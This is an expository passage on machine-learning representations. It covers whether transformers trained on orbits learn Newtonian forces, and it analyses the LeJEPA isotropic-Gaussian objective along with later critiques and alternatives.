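The probe gave mixed results in two simpler worlds. In one, a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line and can step left, step right or stay. "Right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at the first position, so a model that tracks position should treat them alike. Every network predicted a legal move every time. But on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing those that end at different positions. An LSTM, an older network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92. One possible reason is that the LSTM has to keep the position in memory, whereas a transformer can reread all the moves at every step.

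The other world was the board game Othello. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. It was worse at distinguishing different boards when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). The next-token loss does little to make a model separate boards with the same next moves at that point in the game, so this looks like a mild form of the merging in the coloured-objects example.

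However, a model with a low score may still have learned a lot about the state. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same Othello probe, so by this measure pretraining did not help. Yet pretraining raised accuracy at judging which player had more pieces on the board from 75% to 96%. Networks with better probe scores did tend to perform better on such tasks.

### Two ways to reach the same position

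A model can predict an orbit without computing forces, so accurate predictions don't establish what it has learned about gravity. Suppose a planet circles a Sun-like star once a year at a distance of 1, where 1 is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and someone records its position every hundredth of a year. The previous position was (0.9980, −0.0628), and the current one is (1, 0).

A Newtonian method extends the last movement and corrects it for the star's pull. With *M* for the star's mass and Δ*t* for the time step,

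$$r_{\text{next}}=2r_{\text{now}}-r_{\text{before}}-\frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{|r_{\text{now}}|^3}\,r_{\text{now}}$$

In these units *GM* is 39.5, so the pull shifts the planet 0.0039 towards the star and the next position is (0.9980, 0.0628). A Keplerian method identifies the orbit as a circle and moves the planet another 3.6 degrees along it, which gives the same position. Both methods therefore have the same next-token loss, but only the Newtonian method calculates the acceleration due to gravity, from which the force follows directly.

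*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that transformers tend to learn the Keplerian method, and that three built-in assumptions can lead them to the Newtonian one:

- **Smoothness.** With 7,000 separate tokens per axis, a network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. The paper therefore trains the model to predict continuous coordinates, using squared error.
- **Stability.** Small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, and can send a planet into its star. Adding random noise to past positions during training teaches the model to correct such errors.
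- **Locality.** In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's current position and velocity determine what happens next. The paper therefore lets the transformer see only the last two positions, which are enough to estimate both.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, but bins worked better for them, perhaps because of the second assumption. In the newer experiments, continuous prediction without added noise could do worse than bins when training data were plentiful, but with well-chosen noise it did better than bins at every data size tested.

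To find out which method the transformer had learned, the researchers fitted linear probes to its internal features. The table shows the share of variance that the best probe explained:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a context of 100 positions, the model represented the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, but with only two positions it represented the force better than the ellipse. The longer context also gave more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the model with the lower prediction error would therefore get the weaker representation of force.

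The limit of two positions would not transfer directly to the original data, because two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving but not the mass of its star, which varied up to tenfold in Vafa and colleagues' simulations. The researchers also knew which law they wanted when they chose the limit. Because they used linear probes, they did not show that the Newtonian transformer would extrapolate correctly from a few force labels, which is what the original experiment tested.

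### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute this result more to the test than to the model. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and no extra assumptions. In new conditions, a linear probe on the frozen model predicted forces with a correlation of 0.91 to the true ones. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the transformer had made force much easier to extract.

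Fine-tuning had mainly changed the deeper layers, where speed and distance from the star became harder to decode. The star's mass was the same throughout the fine-tuning data, and Internò and colleagues argue that such narrow data led the network to discard features it would need elsewhere.

This weakens the claim that the pretrained model had learned nothing about forces, but does not show that it had learned Newton's law precisely. The linear probe's average error was still 24.5%, and its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. Narrow data probably do not explain the strange formulas either, because Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned that model on systems with many different stars.

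The two tests also measure different things, since a model can contain information about force without using it when it learns a new task. The linear probe is more relevant if the model will be frozen, and the inductive bias probe is more relevant if it will be fine-tuned.

### The objective, the architecture and the data

The version of the transformer limited to two positions learned forces, and it was also trained to predict the next step. The method a transformer learns from next-step prediction can therefore depend on other parts of the training setup.

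Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the next-token loss and used a transformer of almost the same size, but expressed positions relative to the star and added a loss for predicting how each body's features change over time. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the average cosine between predicted and true force directions rose from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect. This is a clear improvement, though from a single pretraining run. The result is still weak because it is equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees, even though the force always points straight at the star.

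More varied data might favour Newton's method without such changes. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), a commentary on his own group's paper, Ziming Liu notes that fitting ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic motion. Newton's laws cover both, so training on both might make a model more likely to learn forces. The group did not test this, but studies of other tasks offer some support. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that networks trained on a single task represented the same world in quite different ways, and that training on several tasks made the representations more alike. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), training on more tasks generally made unseen mathematical properties easier to decode, but success on new tasks depended on which tasks the network had learned together.

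The problem also occurs outside next-token training. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that agents trained partly on reward could control simple simulated machines well even when their internal predictions of the machines' motion were inaccurate.

### From orbits to general models

The orbit experiment is most relevant to models trained on one kind of scientific data. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* mentions efforts to predict the properties of compounds nobody has made yet. Accurate predictions on familiar compounds would not show that such a model had learned the underlying chemistry.

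The orbit transformer's failure cannot show what general language models have learned, because their training text includes Newton's law and many explanations and problems that use it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three such models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions from a planet's orbit and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems. The full inductive bias probe was impractical because it requires fine-tuning or many costly runs.

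*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and Melchior, 2026) tested eleven leading models in simulated worlds with invented laws of motion, so that they could not rely on memorised physics. The models could propose experiments, study the results and revise their theories. In May 2026, the strongest models solved only half of the worlds and consistently failed when they had to uncover hidden structure. The results show a limit on how well these models could infer unfamiliar laws from data, but they do not isolate the effect of next-token pretraining, because the task also requires planning good experiments and reasoning over a long series of results.

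## LeJEPA and the search for an objective that suits unknown tasks

The researchers who got a transformer to represent forces knew which law they wanted, but developers of general-purpose encoders rarely know the downstream tasks that well. They can collect sample tasks and optimise performance on those directly, or look for an objective that works tolerably well whatever the tasks turn out to be.

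### Training a learning rule on sample tasks

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) took the direct approach in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They started from a mismatch like the one described earlier for autoencoders. A variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to its representation, kept improving on its own objective while its features became sharply worse for classification late in training.

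Ordinary training changes a network's weights to lower a fixed loss. Metz and colleagues replaced the loss with a learned rule that needs no labels. For every neuron, the same small network takes in the neuron's activity and a feedback signal and determines how the neuron's connections change.

The rule itself, however, was trained with labels. The researchers used it to train a fresh network on unlabelled images, then fitted a linear model to that network's representation with a few labelled examples and measured the model's error on other examples. They adjusted the rule's parameters θ to reduce this error, averaged over many sample tasks and summed over the steps *t* of training:

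$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\sum_t \text{probe error}(\phi_t)\Big]$$

φ<sub>t</sub> denotes the network's weights after *t* applications of the rule. The quantity in brackets is close to what later users care about, unlike any reconstruction or matching loss.

The rule worked on data it had not been trained on. With ten labelled examples per class, its features classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing better than the features of a variational autoencoder or a network trained only on the labelled examples. The researchers had developed the rule on networks with two to five layers of at most 512 neurons, but it also worked with 11 layers and with 10,000 neurons per layer.

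Two limits may explain why the learned rule did not replace hand-designed proxies. Training it took 512 parallel workers about eight days, even with small, fully connected networks and images of at most 16 by 16 pixels. The sample tasks were also a mismatched proxy for tasks in general, because they all used images and the rule became specialised in them. After 30 hours of training, the rule improved the classification of film reviews by almost 10% over an untrained network. After 200 hours, its results on reviews had dropped, while its score on the image tasks was still improving.

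### Joint-embedding prediction and collapse

LeJEPA, which appeared in November 2025, uses no sample tasks. Like the earlier I-JEPA, it is a joint-embedding prediction method, which trains an encoder so that the representation of one view of an input predicts the representation of another view of the same input.

As in other view-matching methods, the encoder could minimise the prediction loss by giving every input the same output, which is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the outputs vary along only a few of the available directions. Developers prevent collapse with negative pairs, whitening or a slowly changing teacher, and they often have to combine several such techniques and tune them carefully.

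In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) asked what distribution representations should have if nobody knows the tasks. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. A collapsed representation does not have this shape, so a loss term that enforces it should also prevent collapse.

### Why equal variances help

The argument starts with linear probes. To keep a probe from fitting noise, users often add a ridge penalty on its coefficients β:

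$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\beta^\top z_i\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the representation of example *i* and *y*<sub>i</sub> its label. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, so the probe underestimates every real effect. For a feature with variance *v*, independent of the others, it keeps a fraction *v*/(*v* + λ) of the signal. Take two features with a total variance of 2 and a penalty of 0.1:

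| Variances | Signal kept if the task uses feature 1 | Signal kept if it uses feature 2 | Sum of 1/*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 91% | 91% | 2.0 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 95% | 50% | 10.5 |

Making the first feature stronger improves one task by 4 points and worsens the other by 41. Balestriero and LeCun prove more generally that for any unequal variances, some task has a larger bias than it would with equal variances of the same total.

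The last column concerns label noise. Without a penalty, the total variance of the fitted coefficients across training samples is proportional to the sum of 1/*v*, so it is about five times as large in the second row. This does not carry over to the predictions, because rescaling a feature in unpenalised least squares changes its coefficient but not the predictions. A user can also rescale the features to equal variance before fitting a penalised probe, as long as none has zero variance. The linear argument therefore gives a strong reason to avoid collapse but a weaker reason to avoid mildly unequal variances.

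It also compares representations that contain the same features at different strengths, but doesn't specify which features those should be. As with InfoNCE, an encoder could meet the condition by encoding only colour. In LeJEPA, the prediction loss determines which features the encoder learns, so the choice of views still matters, much as it does in the spectral account of two-view learning.

### Why a Gaussian

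Equal variances are enough for linear probes. The Gaussian shape comes from probes that predict a label by averaging the labels of nearby examples. If the examples are denser on one side of a point, that side dominates the average and biases the prediction. For small neighbourhoods, the part of the squared bias that depends on the distribution *p* of the representations is proportional to

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2$$

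which measures how steeply the density changes relative to its own size. For given variances, *J* is at least the sum of 1/*v*, and only a Gaussian reaches that minimum. The sum is smallest when the variances are equal, so the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution of all those with the same total variance.

The proof assumes that the correct answer is equally likely to change along any direction of the representation. This is a reasonable way to express complete ignorance of the tasks, but it is still an assumption about them. For another kind of probe, which gives nearer examples more weight, the result instead bounds the worst case.

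### Testing a cloud through its shadows

Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so LeJEPA checks one-dimensional projections of it. If the projections along every direction follow the standard bell curve, the cloud must be an isotropic Gaussian. The regulariser, called SIGReg, draws random directions *a* and computes for each one

$$T(a)=N\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\,it\,a^\top z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2w(t)\,dt$$

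where *N* is the size of the batch and *w* is a weight that keeps the integral finite. The first term inside the bars is the empirical characteristic function, which summarises the distribution of the projections, and the second is its target. At *t* = 1 the target is 0.61. If every representation has collapsed to zero, the first term is 1. For large Gaussian batches with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along the chosen direction, it is about 0.39 and 0.95.

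SIGReg averages *T* over many directions, typically 1,024, and draws new ones at every step. The complete loss is

$$L=(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

with a recommended weight γ of 0.05. If the test checked only the mean and variance of each projection, the method would become equivalent to VICReg, one of the methods from the face experiments. Balestriero and LeCun advise against this, because many degenerate distributions also have the right mean and variance.

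LeJEPA trained networks reliably without a teacher or negative pairs. About 50 networks from eight architecture families, pretrained on ten ImageNet classes, all reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy with a linear probe. On the full ImageNet, a large vision transformer reached 79%.

LeJEPA's training loss also predicted the quality of its features well, unlike the losses of DINOv3. Across runs with different settings, the loss had a rank correlation with probe accuracy of about 0.85 in magnitude, which rose to nearly 0.99 after the researchers divided the loss by γ<sup>0.4</sup>. But the probes classified images from the dataset used in pretraining, and the researchers needed labels to find the exponent. A developer could use the loss to choose settings for that kind of task, but the correlation provides no evidence about segmentation or depth estimation.

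Results on new datasets were more mixed. The table gives average accuracy over eight of them, with frozen encoders pretrained on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Parameters | Epochs | 1 label per class | 10 labels per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 304 million | 100 | 29.55 | 60.95 | 79.48 |
| I-JEPA | 632 million | 300 | 30.20 | 60.51 | 78.50 |
| Improved I-JEPA | 632 million | 300 | 32.05 | 62.92 | 80.70 |

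LeJEPA did well for an encoder half the size with a third of the training. However, it was slightly behind with one label per class, where the theorem suggests its advantage should be largest because bias and noise matter most when labels are scarce.

Pretraining on relevant images helped more clearly. After pretraining with LeJEPA on 11,000 galaxy images, small networks classified galaxy types better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had learned from ordinary photographs. LeJEPA's objective stayed the same, but the developers used what they knew about the task to choose the data.

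### Worst cases and natural tasks

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that equal variances are best only in the worst case over all possible tasks. Natural tasks have structure, and a representation that matches this structure can do better on them.

The two-feature example gives an idea of how much there is to gain. If feature 1 decides 80% of the tasks and feature 2 the rest, the best variances are about 1.37 and 0.63. They keep 91.8% of the signal on average, compared with 90.9% for equal variances, while tasks that use feature 2 keep 86%. The more extreme split of 1.9 and 0.1 beats equal variances on average only if feature 1 decides more than 91% of the tasks. The objection is correct, but in this example ignorance costs less than one point. The cost would be higher with a heavier penalty, or if most of the variance went to features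 that no task uses. (In the opening section, anticipating the task family gained far more, but there the developers chose which distinctions to preserve and not just how strong to make them.)

Das and Chaudhari also show that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They took batches of 256 64-dimensional representations, confined each batch to 48 dimensions, and adjusted the representations by gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. All these batches passed the test for an isotropic Gaussian at the usual 5% level, as did 90% of batches confined to only 32 dimensions.

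The reason is sampling noise. In a batch confined to *r* of *d* dimensions, the variance of the projections differs from one random direction to another. The size of these differences, itself measured as a variance, is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

which is 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. A genuine Gaussian batch of 256 also shows random differences, of about 2/256, or 0.008, so the two are hard to tell apart. Testing more directions changes neither number. A batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002, and at that size SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

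Because the researchers built these batches to pass the test, they show what SIGReg permits and not what training produces. For trained encoders, Das and Chaudhari used the participation ratio, another measure of the effective number of directions:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_k v_k\big)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}$$

The participation ratio is 2 for two variances of 1 and 1, and about 1.1 for variances of 1.9 and 0.1. An encoder trained with SIGReg on TinyImageNet, with 64 output numbers, had a ratio of 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. An isotropic Gaussian would have a ratio of 64, so these LeJEPA features are not isotropic.

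### Long vectors for clear images

Part of the problem is a conflict between the two terms of the loss. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction. The prediction loss creates a dependence. Suppose all views of image *i* have length ρ<sub>i</sub>, and let *D*<sub>i</sub> measure how much their directions disagree. The prediction loss is then proportional to

$$\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$$

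A clear photograph of a ferret might have disagreement 0.1, and one of a half-hidden ferret 0.4. If one vector must have length 2 and the other length 1, giving the clear image the longer vector makes the sum 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. Giving the longer vector to the half-hidden ferret makes it 1.7. Training favors the smaller sum, so it gives ambiguous images shorter vectors. These images also tend to lie in particular directions, between the classes they resemble, so length depends on direction.

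Das and Chaudhari propose a regulariser, PolarReg, that permits this. It pushes the lengths towards the distribution they would have in an isotropic Gaussian and spreads the directions evenly over a sphere, but doesn't require the two to be independent. On 100 ImageNet classes, a simple version reached 81.00% accuracy, compared with 79.98% when a penalty for dependence was added. The final version of PolarReg reached 82.42%, and SIGReg reached 78.92%.

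After 400 epochs on the full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 78.8% accuracy, against 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. It matched VISReg's final accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. The comparison with LeJEPA itself covers only 100 epochs, after which PolarReg led by 1.6 points with the same large encoder. The length of an image's vector is also a useful sign of whether the image will be classified correctly. A linear probe was right on 76.7% of all test images, but on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest vectors.

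These results count against the independence that a Gaussian requires, but they are compatible with the argument for equal variances. Das and Chaudhari prove that a representation that meets PolarReg's two conditions has a variance within 2/√*d* of 1 in every direction, or within 0.125 if the representation has 256 numbers. On TinyImageNet, the simple version of PolarReg had a participation ratio of 49 to 53, so it came closer to equal variances than SIGReg did.

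A regulariser that is better for one task is also not necessarily better for another. The table shows linear-probe accuracy for frozen encoders pretrained on ImageNet. In the table, iBOT is the complete older method that DINOv3's patch-level loss comes from.

| Method | Encoder size | Epochs | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | large | 100 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 91.2 |
| VISReg | large | 100 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 92.3 |
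| PolarReg | large | 100 | 77.2 | 66.3 | 86.2 |
| PolarReg | large | 400 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 92.0 |
| iBOT | base | 400 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 93.7 |

LeJEPA and VISReg are tied on ImageNet but 9.5 points apart on cars, although both test random projections. After 100 epochs, PolarReg leads on ImageNet but is last on flowers. iBOT relies on a teacher and has no comparable theorem, yet it has the best score in every column with a smaller encoder. The comparison is rough because the computation per epoch differs between methods, but a provably good distribution has evidently not yet produced the best features.

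### Which assumptions the theorem needs

Tandon, Borgi and colleagues, including Balestriero, examine the theorem's geometric assumptions in *LocaLeJEPA* (2026). The theorem holds for ordinary Euclidean space, but many encoders scale their vectors to length one. This places the vectors on a sphere, where they cannot be Gaussian. Earlier work found that the uniform distribution is optimal there.

The Gaussian can be a poor fit even in Euclidean space. Photographs of an object on a turntable form a closed loop, since the first view returns after a full turn. A representation that preserves this loop is a ring rather than a Gaussian cloud. Tandon and colleagues argue that pushing the representation towards a Gaussian tears the natural shape of the data.

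Their method, LocaLeJEPA, sorts each batch into neighbourhoods. It pushes the points in each neighbourhood towards an even spread within a ball but lets the neighbourhoods lie anywhere. In one test, a probe estimated the angles of two figurines that turned independently. The average error was 2.7 degrees with LocaLeJEPA's features and 3.3 degrees with LeJEPA's.

The gains on ImageNet were much larger. The table shows linear-probe accuracy for a small vision transformer, averaged over three training runs:

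| Method | ImageNet | Average of seven other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, published settings | 44.6 | 60.5 |
| LeJEPA, LocaLeJEPA's optimisation settings | 51.6 | 64.3 |
| LocaLeJEPA, one neighbourhood | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| LocaLeJEPA, four neighbourhoods | 62.1 | 72.3 |

Most of the improvement over the second row appeared with a single neighbourhood, so it did not come from dividing the batch. With one neighbourhood, LocaLeJEPA differs from LeJEPA in using a ball instead of a Gaussian and in leaving the centre of the cloud free. The experiments do not separate these two changes, so the improvement may not come from the ball.

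The baseline is another reason for caution. With a larger encoder, Tandon and colleagues report 54.7% for LeJEPA and 61.0% for their own method, but Balestriero and LeCun had reached about 75% with LeJEPA on the same type of encoder after the same number of epochs. The improvement Tandon and colleagues report may not hold against a well-tuned LeJEPA run.

Common practice also departs from the theorem, which is about the representation that a probe reads. In the standard setup, as Tandon and colleagues describe it, the regulariser acts on the output of a projector, while later probes read the encoder below it. Even a perfectly Gaussian projector output would not guarantee that the encoder's features have the optimal distribution.

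### The regret of a fixed target

An even spread seems a natural choice when the tasks are unknown, but it can be costly if the representation has to be very compact. Stiles and Wornell (2026) calculate this cost. They allow the representation *Z* to carry at most *R* bits of information about each input, and define the loss *D*(*Z*) as the average amount by which the best predictions from *Z* are worse than those from the full input. The average runs over all later tasks, weighted by how common they are. If *Z*<sub>a,R</sub> is the best representation for a proxy target *a*, the regret of choosing that target is

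$$\text{Reg}(a,R)=D(Z_{a,R})-D^*(R)$$

where *D*\*(*R*) is the lowest loss that any representation with *R* bits can reach.

In their main model, the inputs are Gaussian and each task is a noisy linear function of them. A single target of this kind always ranks the features in the same order, however many bits there are to distribute. But the best order for several tasks can change with the budget. Suppose 255 of every 256 tasks need feature 1 with moderate precision, and the remaining one needs feature 2 with extreme precision. The losses below follow from their formula:

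| Budget | Best split (feature 1, feature 2) | Loss | Loss with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8, 0 | 0.56 | 4.03 |
| 32 bits | about 14, 18 | 0.00035 | 0.0020 |

With 8 bits, all of them should go to the common tasks. With 32 bits, the common tasks already have enough precision, and extra bits help the rare task more. A target that ranks feature 1 first gives it at least half of the bits, so with 32 bits the target's loss is at least that of an equal split, which is 5.7 times the lowest possible loss. With 8 bits, a target that ranks feature 2 first also has at least the loss of an equal split, which is then 7.2 times the lowest possible. Every fixed Gaussian target therefore has a large regret at one of the two budgets.

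The example is deliberately extreme. For milder cases, where no task has a signal-to-noise ratio above 2 in any direction, Stiles and Wornell prove that one fixed target stays within 16% of the lowest loss at every budget. But the developer has to average over the actual tasks to construct that target, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a generic objective such as reconstruction.

In an experiment on CelebA faces, the better objective depended on the bit budget. The researchers compressed features from a frozen ImageNet classifier using either a specialist objective, which predicted five attributes such as wavy hair and high cheekbones, or a generalist objective, which reconstructed the features. The later tasks were to predict four other attributes, including smiling and eyeglasses. The specialist did better at small budgets and the generalist at large ones, switching at about 17 bits for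 one compression method and 21 for another. Among 28 pairs of objectives, the order reversed between the smallest and largest budgets in 9 pairs with the first method and 13 with the second.

This matters most to developers who compress representations for storage or transmission, because they choose the number of bits explicitly. The experiment did not train a new encoder for each bit budget, so it is weaker evidence about pretraining.

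### A score that prefers the wrong dataset

Developers must also choose pretraining data without knowing the downstream tasks. One proposal is to prefer the dataset from which a learner with limited computation can learn the most structure. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, tested whether a simple score of this kind ranks datasets in the same order as accuracy on a later task.

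Each example was a sequence of 64 tokens with a long background and a short ending. In dataset A, the background followed a rich, repetitive grammar, but only 10% of the endings contained the pattern relevant to the later task, deciding whether two tokens belonged to the same group. Dataset B had a less regular background, but 95% of its endings contained this pattern. Li trained a small transformer on each dataset to predict the next token, and scored the datasets mainly by the lowest validation loss the transformer reached. Li then used a probe on the frozen transformer to perform the task on sequences with altered backgrounds.

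A had the better score in all three training runs, by about 1.2 each time. B was more accurate on the task in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and A was more accurate in the third, by 0.6 points. When Li made the endings equally informative in both datasets, A still had a clearly better score, but the average difference in accuracy almost disappeared. The background evidently determined the score, even though the task did not depend on the background.

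Some of B's advantage may come from the probe's training data, because labels in A were random wherever the ending was uninformative. When Li used only informative examples, B was ahead in all three runs, but A then supplied only about a tenth as many examples for the probe. The score is also crude, because a dataset that repeated a single token would have a validation loss close to zero and therefore a nearly perfect score. A better measure of structure would avoid that mistake, but to choose correctly between A and B it would also have to weight the few tokens at the end of each sequence more heavily than the grammar before them, and only the later task provides a reason to do so.
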